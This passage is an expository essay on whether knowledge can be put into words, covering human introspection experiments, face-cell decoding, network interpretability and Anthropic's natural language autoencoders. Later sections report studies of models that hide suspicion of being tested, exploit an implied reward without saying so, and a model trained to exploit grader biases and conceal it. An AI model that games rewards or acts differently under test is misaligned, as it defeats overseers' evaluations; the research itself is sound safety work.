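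The stocking experiment may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, that the experimenters probably asked about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair to the one before unless it is worse. She will end up with the pair on the right, but only because she looked at it last. She could truthfully deny that its position influenced her, yet she might have answered correctly if asked about the order in which she compared the pairs.

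More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make many choices between options that differed in several ways and then say how much weight they had given each feature. Their answers agreed fairly well with the weights that best explained their choices. Some of this agreement may not come from introspection, because people could have inferred the weights from the choices they remembered, as an observer could.

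### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to detect when people give false reasons for their choices. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

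Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even when counting those they later said they had suspected. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the woman they had chosen did not have. Such a feature cannot have been the reason for the original choice, so the experimenters could identify a confabulation without knowing how the participant had actually made the choice.

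Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. They found few differences between the reasons people gave for swapped photographs and for unswapped ones. This makes it reasonable to suspect that people make up many of their ordinary reasons in the same way, but the experiment can't confirm it. Someone who remembers her reasons on most trials may still improvise when she has forgotten which of two similar strangers she picked, and the improvised answer may sound just like the others.

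What people report also depends on how the experimenter asks. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped people go back over the moment of choosing step by step. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with this interview, compared with 33% without it. Most people had therefore kept enough information to notice the trick, but the usual question did not bring it out.

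### When to trust a verbal report

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had a theory about which questions work. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they proposed that people can report what they are currently attending to, or have attended to a moment ago, because this information is in short-term memory. They cannot report steps that never enter it. The theory leads to different expectations for different kinds of report:

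- Someone who says aloud what is already running through her head in words, such as the figures in a sum, should report it accurately, and talking should not change how she does the sum.
- Someone who has to turn an image into words should work more slowly, but otherwise in much the same way.
- Someone who has to explain or justify what she is doing must think about something extra, so the request may change the process she is reporting on.

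People who report on a task after finishing it should do so immediately and describe one particular occasion. Asking a shopper why she generally likes certain stockings invites her to theorize about herself.

A meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) supports the distinction between thinking aloud and giving explanations. It covered 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task. Asking them for explanations changed their performance, often for the better. These results don't show whether the reports people give while thinking aloud are complete.

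According to Ericsson and Simon, a Go player can recite the moves she considered because she attended to each in turn, but she can't report how she reached her feeling about a position because it came to her as a finished result. Recognising a face also usually happens in one step. On this theory, people can't say how they recognise a friend because no intermediate step became available for them to report, not because they are careless. But the theory only concerns what a person can report unaided at the time. Carlson could still point to where he looked, and the psychologists could work out the rest.

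### Rules learned from strings of letters

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber devised a task that let him control what people had the chance to learn. He wrote an artificial grammar, a set of rules for stringing letters together. In a very simple grammar, every string might start with T, continue with any number of Ps and end with S. This grammar allows TS, TPS and TPPPS, but not TSP. Reber's grammar was more complicated and used five letters.

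Reber's participants memorised strings that obeyed a grammar, without knowing that there were any rules. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed the same rules. They were right about 79% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but they could not state the grammar. Reber called this implicit learning and took it to mean that they had unconsciously absorbed the grammar's abstract structure.

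Participants may instead have used a simpler rule. Suppose someone has noticed only that certain pairs of letters never occur together. She rejects strings that contain such a pair and accepts everything else. If half of the test strings are grammatical, and half of the ungrammatical ones contain such a pair, she gets all of the grammatical strings and half of the others right, for a total of 75%. Her score is close to that of Reber's participants, even though she doesn't know the grammar and could state her rule in one sentence.

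Don Dulany and colleagues looked for this kind of knowledge in 1984 by asking people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The marks amounted to many small rules, most of them incomplete, which together accounted for how well people had sorted the strings. Reber and colleagues replied that people might have been guessing which letters to mark because the experimenters required a mark.

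In *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (1994), David Shanks and Mark St. John turned such objections into two requirements for any test of awareness. The test must cover the information that people actually used, and it must be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that they are conscious of. Asking people to state Reber's grammar fails the information requirement if they relied on pairs of letters. An open question such as "What rules did you notice?" probably fails the sensitivity requirement, because people tend not to mention hunches they are unsure of. Shanks and St. John found no convincing case of unconscious learning that met both requirements. Newell and Shanks reached a similar conclusion about decision making, and added that a test should be reliable and given soon after the judgment, before people forget.

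Small samples make tests of awareness even less sensitive. Miguel Vadillo and colleagues showed this in 2016 for a task in which people find a target on a screen faster when its surroundings repeat. In 78.5% of the tests they collected, participants showed no statistically significant awareness of the repetition, but the pooled results showed some awareness. The 31 laboratories that studied the robber had the same problem, since none could detect the small effect alone.

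These criticisms weaken the case that people learn rules without any awareness, but they don't show that people can say everything they have learned. In a 1989 study, Robert Mathews and colleagues asked learners to stop from time to time and tell an unseen partner how to sort the strings. Partners who had only these instructions did better than chance, so the learners could state something useful, but the partners did worse than the learners. The learners may have had knowledge they could not state, or their instructions may have been hasty or hard to follow.

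The experimenters knew the grammar that had produced the strings, but not what any learner had stored. If a learner says "I reject anything with S before P", she describes the grammar poorly but may be describing her own method perfectly. Checking this would require evidence of her method other than her sorting and her words, and none of these experiments measured brain activity.

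## Reading recognition from outside, in brains and artificial networks

A macaque can't tell anyone what face it sees, but the face can be reconstructed from recordings of its neurons. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded 205 neurons in two macaques that were looking at photographs of faces. From the firing rates alone, the researchers reconstructed portraits that closely resembled the photographs.

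### Redrawing a face from 205 neurons

The neurons were in face patches, regions towards the side of the brain where many cells respond more to faces than to other objects. To relate the neurons' firing to faces, Chang and Tsao first turned faces into numbers. They marked 58 points by hand on each of 200 photographs, and the positions of the points gave the shape of each face. They then warped every photograph until its points matched those of the average face. They used the term "appearance" for the differences that remained, such as texture. With a statistical method, they found the 25 ways in which the shapes varied most and the 25 ways in which the appearances varied most. A computer could then draw a face from 50 numbers, one for each of these ways.

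They drew 2,000 faces like this and showed them to the monkeys, each for 150 milliseconds. Each neuron followed roughly the same kind of rule as the recogniser that tells Anna from Ben: its firing rate was a sum of measurements, each multiplied by its own number, plus a constant. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the rule as *r* = **c**·**f** + *c*₀, where *r* is the cell's response, **f** is the list of measurements, **c** is the list of multipliers and *c*₀ is the constant. Researchers call this an axis code because the multipliers pick out one direction, or axis, in the space of possible faces.

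One such cell cannot identify anyone, because many faces produce the same total. Two cells with different multipliers can do better, as the toy measurements show.

| Face (eye score, nose score) | First cell: 3 × eyes − 2 × nose + 1 | Second cell: eyes + nose |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (2, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| A stranger (4, 4) | 5 | 8 |

An onlooker who knows both rules and reads 5 and 3 from the cells can calculate the face's scores. The readings give two equations, 3*e* − 2*n* + 1 = 5 and *e* + *n* = 3. Only *e* = 2 and *n* = 1 satisfy both, so the face has Anna's scores.

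Chang and Tsao had fifty unknowns instead of two, and their cells were noisy. Their program used the responses to 1,999 faces to learn how to convert firing rates into the fifty measurements. It then applied the conversion to the one face they had left out. It matched the recovered measurements to the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In a separate test, 78 people tended to match the redrawn face to the original rather than to a very similar face.

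The axis rule also predicts that a cell will respond equally to two faces that look completely different if they give it the same total, as Anna and the stranger do for the first cell above. Chang and Tsao worked out a cell's multipliers while they were still recording from it, designed faces that should all have the same total, and showed them to the monkey. The cell responded almost identically to all of them. This counts against the older idea that each cell fires most for one particular face and less the more a face differs from it. In a direct comparison on new faces, the axis rule accounted for 57% of the variation in firing and the older rule for 42%. A cell's responses to the same face vary so much between showings that even its own other responses to that face accounted for only about 71%.

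The rule for each cell takes one sentence, but the measurements in it are hard to name. Changing the first shape measurement alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together, and English has no word for that combination. Someone could still read out the fifty numbers, rounded to whole numbers of up to three digits, in about a minute, and a listener with the drawing program could produce the portrait. Scientific American's *How We Save Face* suggests that such a compact code may explain how primates could tell billions of individuals apart without billions of face cells. Even if each of the fifty numbers could only be high or low, they would distinguish about a quadrillion faces.

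### A code that changes after a tenth of a second

Tsao's later work shows that the code is more complicated than it seemed when the 2017 results came out and Caltech's *Cracking the Code of Facial Recognition* quoted the researchers as having found "the full code for realistic facial identity". In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Shi, Bi, Tsao and colleagues recorded face cells while macaques looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They calculated each cell's multipliers separately for successive moments after a picture appeared.

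For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, a typical cell treated faces and other objects alike and fired more for whatever looked more like a face, which is useful for detecting faces. Then, within about 20 milliseconds, the multipliers for faces changed across the whole population, while those for objects stayed the same. In one face patch, 62% of the cells reversed their preference along the main dimensions that separate faces from objects. Many also began to respond to features that distinguish one face from another, such as the distance between the eyes.

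Shi and colleagues then tried to redraw faces from responses in the two periods. A program that learned from early responses failed completely on late ones, and the reverse also failed. Programs that learned from late responses, or from both periods together, redrew faces reasonably well. Chang and Tsao had averaged firing between 50 and 300 milliseconds after each face appeared, so their single rule must have blended two different ones. Their decoding still worked, but a correct description of the code now has to include when one set of multipliers replaces the other and for which pictures, which makes it longer than the 2017 version but still short enough to say aloud.

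A harder objection is that decoding a face from some cells doesn't show that the animal uses those cells to recognise it. Rossion and Taubert (2017) make this objection in a commentary with the same title as the original paper, *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They point out that macaques need hundreds of training trials to tell individual monkeys apart by their faces and then do worse with new photographs. They also cite an experiment in which removing the region that holds most of the macaque's face cells had only a small effect on recognising individuals but badly impaired judging where another face was looking. They add that different spoken words would also produce different patterns in a monkey's auditory cortex, and a computer might reconstruct the words from those patterns, but nobody would conclude that the monkey understood English.

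Rossion and Taubert also complain that Chang and Tsao never said what result would have counted as failure. Perhaps a similar fifty-number description of round fruits would have worked just as well on the same cells. The 2026 experiment partly answers this, since the cells behaved differently for faces and other objects. Shi and colleagues also address whether the animal uses the cells, citing evidence that stimulating face patches distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects. That suggests the cells contribute to seeing faces, but it doesn't show that a macaque relies on them to tell individuals apart. The reconstructions are therefore better evidence about what information the cells carry than about how recognition works.

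The faces in the 2017 experiment were also all strangers. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that researchers had tested the axis code only on unfamiliar faces. Shi and colleagues mention a report that familiarity also changes the late part of the response. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* comes closer to Polanyi's case of a familiar face. Using the responses of 36 face-responsive human neurons, a program correctly classified faces as familiar or unknown 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

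How human neurons store a person's identity is also unsettled. Cao (2025) describes two rival models. In one, many neurons each respond to features that many faces share, and brain scans have found signs of an axis code of this kind in people. In the other, a few highly selective neurons each respond to a particular individual. Successful decoding doesn't always help to choose between such models. In *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*, a program used the activity of 57 macaque neurons to tell 12 human faces apart at better than chance, but the results could not distinguish between two theories of what the neurons encoded.

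### A curve detector written by hand

Researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial network exactly, without electrodes. Between 2020 and 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used this advantage to explain a family of curve-detecting neurons in an image recogniser called InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves that face a particular way.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) traces how the network builds these detectors. The earliest layers find short edges. Later layers combine edges into lines and slight curves, and then into full curves. A curve detector has positive weights from line detectors whose lines run along the curve at each point, and the same pattern of weights, rotated, detects curves facing other ways. More than 50,000 weights take part, but these few sentences cover the main idea.

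They then tested the description by writing a set of weights by hand to follow the same plan, instead of training a network. The resulting neurons detected curves in much the same way as the originals. The description had passed a demanding test, since it let them rebuild the mechanism without copying its weights. Because the original network had learned from ordinary photographs, this case is closer to face recognition than the network that learned clock arithmetic. But geometry can already define a curve, the photograph-trained network had thousands of other neurons, and Cammarata and colleagues did not describe how it recognises a cat.

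### Classifiers that have to go through words

Another way to find out how much of recognition can be put into words is to make a classifier use them. CLIP is a system that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and people usually classify a photograph with it by scoring the photograph against the name of each category. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick instead asked a language model for visible features of each category, scored the photograph against phrases such as "a hen, which has two legs", and chose the category with the highest average score. This made CLIP a few percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, and the feature scores looked like reasons for its answers.

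In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Karsten Roth and colleagues tested whether the descriptions caused the improvement by replacing the features with random words and strings of characters while keeping the category names. On many tests, the nonsense improved accuracy about as much as the real descriptions had, so most of the benefit can't have come from facts about hens. Every phrase still contained the word "hen", and CLIP had already learned from its training what hens look like, so it could recognize one without relying on the description.

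A concept bottleneck model imposes that restriction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained one network to judge 112 named features of a bird, such as the shape of its beak, and a second to choose among 200 species using only those judgments. Together they identified the species correctly about 76% of the time, compared with about 82% for a single network that predicted the species directly from the photograph.

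The six-point loss depends on that list of features and how well the first network judged them, so it does not measure what words in general leave out. A better list might recover some of the loss. Accuracy rose to about 80% when Koh and colleagues trained both networks together, but the improvement may not come entirely from the named features. A score of 0.62 for "hooked beak" in one species and 0.58 in another can pass on information that has nothing to do with beaks. Although the second network worked from words, the first still had to recognise a hooked beak in a photograph, and nobody had stated how it did that.

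### Chess concepts without sentences

Researchers can also pass on what their instruments find without using words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. Each direction might represent a concept that AlphaZero used to choose moves.

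The researchers kept the candidate concepts that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated each concept, without stating the concept in words. The grandmasters first chose moves on their own, then studied positions with AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts.

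All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final test, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain could easily be luck, since one more correct answer in a test of sixteen positions is worth about 6 points. The study also had no comparison group of equally strong players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices. Even so, the larger gains suggest that people can take in knowledge from a network without anyone first putting it into words. Polanyi expected teaching to work like this, with pupils discovering for themselves what connects the examples.

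The grandmasters might have been able to describe what they had learned, as Heimer Carlson eventually helped to do for chick sexing. If so, the examples would have been a first step towards a description rather than a substitute for one.

### Translating activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to translate a model's activations directly into words. They work mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. An autoencoder compresses its input into another form and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. Theirs uses three copies of the same model, and the intermediate form is ordinary text.

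Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the process as a round trip from an activation to text and back:

1. The first copy, which never changes, reads some text. Researchers stop at one word and take the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives this list in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes a few short paragraphs about it.
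3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers of its own.
4. A program compares the two lists. Training adjusts the reconstructor to come closer next time and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help it do so.

Both copies get preliminary training before the round-trip training begins. When the researchers started with unmodified copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. They therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many pieces of text and asked it to summarise what a model would be considering at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

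The reconstruction score runs from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average activation, to 1, which is a perfect copy:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average)

The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, which means they recovered 60% to 80% of the variance. At a score of 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of the variance. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the reconstruction is typically about 55% as far from the true activation as the average activation is.

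In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with a man seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

To test whether the plan was real, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in an older model. The description had therefore captured something that influenced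 the next line, but probably not the whole plan.

### What the reconstruction score measures

The reconstructor that reads the description is another copy of the model, which is the main reason a score of 0.7 doesn't show that 70% of what the model represents can be put into words. If the description mentions a comic rhyme about a carrot, the reconstructor can process those words much as the original model processed the poem, and its own weights will then produce many of the same numbers. Similarly, a woman can remind her brother of the smell of their grandmother's kitchen just by mentioning the kitchen, but that wouldn't tell anyone else what it smelled like.

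The starting scores support this interpretation. The verbaliser first learned to imitate summaries by a model that saw the text but not the activation, and that was enough to reach about half of the final score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions sometimes quote the text outright, which would help the reconstructor in the same way. The descriptions are too short to reproduce the long texts used in training, so quotation can't explain the whole score.

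The two networks could also develop a private code, because the score doesn't depend on whether people can understand the text. In some early experiments that skipped the summaries, the verbaliser's text became garbled while its score kept rising. To look for a hidden code in the finished systems, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. If the reconstructor had relied on odd word choices or on the order of the points, these changes should have lowered the score sharply, but they lowered it only slightly. Cutting a description to two or three sentences, which removes information, lowered it much more.

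Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent, which included removing claims that contradicted each other, also lowered the score considerably. This suggests that the verbaliser sometimes improves the reconstruction by listing several incompatible guesses. Such a list can bring the reconstruction closer to the right numbers even when most of the guesses are false.

The part the system fails to recover is equally hard to interpret. The score was still rising slowly with more training, and each description had to be under 500 word-pieces, so the missing 20% to 40% doesn't measure what words can't express. Variance also doesn't measure importance. In the network that learned clock arithmetic, discarding most of the variation outside five frequencies improved the output, while in another network the small part missing from a description could determine the answer. The researchers also rescaled every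 activation to the same length, so the score doesn't reflect any information in the length.

### Invented details

In the carrot example, the verbaliser wrongly described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such false claims confabulations, although they are not strictly self-reports, because one network is describing another's activation.

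To study the false claims, the researchers ran the verbaliser on ordinary documents and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare each claim with the document. Claims about the general subject were right most often, followed by claims about names, then supposed quotations. The errors were usually related to the truth. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a real work on the subject that the passage did not mention. Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, so these results are approximate.

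A reader can partly guard against invented claims by checking the descriptions of neighbouring words, because a claim that also appears there is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too irregular to settle individual cases. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to single statements. With more training, the verbaliser's reconstruction score rose but its rate of false claims stayed about the same, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of accurate description.

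These checks work only for claims about the document, which anyone can read. If the verbaliser writes that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick, there is no text to check that against, and the verbaliser may be making up the model's thoughts just as it makes up quotations.

So the researchers looked for separate evidence. In one case, a faulty calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A different method, which traces how parts of a network influence an output, showed the same thing. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected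 that some faulty training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found some when they looked.

A third case tests causation more cleanly than the rhyme does. Researchers asked the model for an odd number, but their instructions implied a reward for an even one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the edit into a change in the activation, and got many more odd numbers. The edit in the rhyme experiment might simply have encouraged the word "mouse", whereas this one replaced "reward" with "penalty", and neither word is an answer to the request. The result is fragile, however, because small changes to the instructions altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to reproduce on the public version of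 the model.

### Suspicions the model did not mention

Researchers can use the method to look for things a model represents but leaves out of its answers. Anthropic stages situations to test whether its models behave dangerously, but these tests lose much of their value if a model can tell that they are tests. Anthropic reports that in one such test, about destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

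Nobody can directly observe a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect it. Pushing the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested produced more descriptions of this suspicion, and pushing them the other way produced fewer. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic also tended to reduce the number, though several of the differences were too small to rule out chance. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions reflect something in the model that varies with how much the situation resembles a test.

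The size of the figures means much less, because it depends on how many words were sampled. The researchers sampled fifty words from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the fifty descriptions mentioned a test. On a test about blackmail, the method found suspicion less often than it appeared openly in the model's output. The method missed it even at words right next to the sentence that stated it.

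### Who is doing the describing

A probe is too simple to add much to the activations it reads, but the verbaliser is an entire language model. It may infer more from an activation than the activation contains, and so describe a conclusion that the original model never reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. They also worry that some information may be stored in a form the verbaliser cannot express. Their possible example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Other tools can detect the trigger, but the model may be unable to state it.

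Even a perfect description of an activation would cover only one moment at one layer. It might show that the model is about to rhyme with "rabbit", but not how the model finds rhymes, which depends on the weights. The researchers say that their method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model uses. In this respect the method is weaker than the work on curve detectors, which explained a mechanism well enough for people to rebuild it. But finding such mechanisms can take a great deal of work, as the proofs about small circuits show, whereas a verbaliser can produce a readable paragraph for any activation.

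Descriptions of activations can still reveal something that training stored in the weights, if the model is using it at the time. The researchers tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that one of them, Samuel Marks, and colleagues had trained to misbehave for an earlier study. Its training included documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the automatic graders that score language models. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. A second AI system, acting as an auditor, then had to find the cause of the odd behaviour.

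Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the verbaliser and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the verbaliser was not trained on the documents about it. The verbaliser mainly helped the auditor connect a habit, such as the chocolate, with the idea of exploiting a grader, and did not help it find many more of the individual habits.

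But this verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its own weights already held the story of the study. It may have decoded the story from the activation, or it may have found only a hint there and supplied the rest from its weights. One could test this by making the verbaliser from a copy of Haiku that had not been trained on the documents, giving it the same activations, and checking whether it still described a model that was exploiting its graders.

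## Language models asked what training has taught them

Researchers can also plant a piece of knowledge in a language model, ask the model about it, and check the answer. They fine-tune the model on examples that follow a rule but never state it, then ask for the rule in a new conversation that contains none of the examples. The model cannot read its own weights. If the researchers picked the rule at random, the model cannot work it out from common sense either, so consistently correct answers must come from what fine-tuning changed.

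### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to state the distance and direction from each one to other cities. One example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance fits every point on a huge circle around Sydney, so it takes many such distances to identify the city as Paris. When asked which cities the code names stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time.

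Other copies of GPT-3.5 learned arithmetic functions from pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, and then had to write out the function, in this case "divide by 3 and round down". They managed this for most of the simple functions but struggled with those that multiplied and then added. When the examples came from a mixture of two functions and didn't name either one, the models did poorly, though better than chance.

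Treutlein and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 had inferred the hidden facts during training or had only memorised the examples and worked out the answer when asked. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they put up to 200 of the examples into its prompt. It did worse than the fine-tuned version on all five of their tasks, which suggests that the fine-tuned version had inferred the facts during training.

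"City 50337 is Paris" is a fact about the world, not about the model. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could also describe their own behavior. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, and those trained to prefer risky options, for example, described themselves as risk-seeking. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that had learned from examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

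Reports like these may need very little self-knowledge. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced them by training a very small set of added weights. Adding a single fixed list of numbers to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. Such a list might just make risk more prominent in everything the model does, including how it acts and how it describes itself. The behaviour and the report would then have a common cause, but a model could guess a one-word tendency correctly much more easily than a detailed rule.

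### Choosing for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made lucky guesses less likely by asking models for numbers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of choice, so Macbeth always chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each also had five hidden preferences, all random numbers from −100 to 100. The table uses made-up figures to show how such preferences decide a choice between two hotels, with every feature scored from 0 to 1.

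| Feature | Preference | Hotel A | Adds to A | Hotel B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | −50 | 0.2 | −10 | 0.6 | −30 |
| Room size | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Guest rating | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Noise | −30 | 0.4 | −12 | 0.7 | −21 |
| Age of the building | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 44 | | 47 |

This character takes hotel B. During fine-tuning the models saw 50 choices by each character but never the preferences behind them.

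Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models new choices and calculated which preferences would best explain what they picked. These preferences correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to rate how heavily they were weighing each feature, without making the choice. The ratings correlated with the preferences calculated from the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Before fine-tuning, the same models' ratings had almost no relation to those preferences (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the later correlations.

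The researchers then trained the models on correct ratings for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80, from a study by Adam Morris and colleagues of how people weigh options. Training also raised the correlations for characters that had never appeared in training, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This improvement is harder to interpret because the models used ordinary common sense to choose for these characters, and an outsider with the same common sense might also have guessed the ratings.

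Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices might also have taught the models, as a side effect, to give matching ratings without drawing on whatever produces the choices. The researchers could not check whether this had happened, because OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect the models' weights.

### Good choices, then good reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. They again used 100 fictitious characters with five preferences each, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, in every layer. An adapter is convenient here because researchers can switch off parts of it and see what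 the model loses.

The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. The researchers saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training.

| Checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between the two checkpoints, the model was trained only on more choices. Its reports improved from nearly useless to very good, although it was never trained to report anything.

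In this model, more practice made the knowledge easier to state. Practice may have the opposite effect on people, if Cook was right about why his new riders could describe what they did.

The figure of 0.25 partly reflects how the researchers asked. Qwen3 can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, but Atkinson and colleagues had turned this off. When they turned it on for a separate test, the reports matched the choices fairly well throughout training. They tested only one training run this way and did not investigate why the reports matched better. The model may have worked out its preferences by considering imaginary choices, which would be self-simulation. Whatever the reason, the early checkpoint had access to much more of what it had learned than its immediate answers suggested.

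### Why the layer matters

To find out what had changed between the checkpoints, the researchers switched off the adapter one layer at a time, both from the bottom of the model's 64 layers up and from the top down, and measured how well the remaining adapter kept the choices on target. When they started from the bottom, the later checkpoint's choices deteriorated five or six layers sooner than the earlier one's, so the learned preferences had moved to earlier layers with more training.

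Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing to use it. Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Suppose a model turns preferences into stated ratings around layer 40. A preference that enters at layer 50 can still change the model's choice from hotel A to hotel B, but it enters too late to affect the rating.

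If this is right, forcing a model to store its preferences early should improve its reports. The researchers tried this on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which could not report its preferences accurately after ordinary training.

| Layers that training could change | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|
| All 40 | Poor |
| Only the first 10, 15 or 20 | Much better |
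| All except the first 5, 10 or 15 | Below zero |
| All except the first 20, 25, 30 or 35 | About zero |

This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints because the researchers chose which weights training could change. The bottom rows also show that training fewer weights doesn't always improve reports. Two models can therefore learn the same preferences from the same examples, but only one of them may be able to report them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network can never state what training has stored in its weights.

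The researchers also trained Gemma-4, a family of Google models, in 15 different ways. Good reports appeared only in some runs of the version with 31 billion weights, where they improved along with the choices, without the long delay. In one successful run that the researchers examined, the preferences were again stored in early layers. The delay may therefore be specific to Qwen3, but results from both families give some support to the idea that early storage matters.

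### Shared machinery as a sign of introspection

Even a report that matches the model's choices at 0.83 could come from a different part of the network than the choices do. Atkinson and colleagues reasoned that if choices and reports draw on the same stored preferences, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both.

They tested this on new characters. For each one they trained two small adapters on identical data, one on top of the early checkpoint and one on top of the later one. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately. For each adapter they estimated how much every part contributed to the choice, and separately how much it contributed to the report. They then compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 when the lists have nothing in common:

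similarity = (**d** · **r**) / (|**d**| |**r**|)

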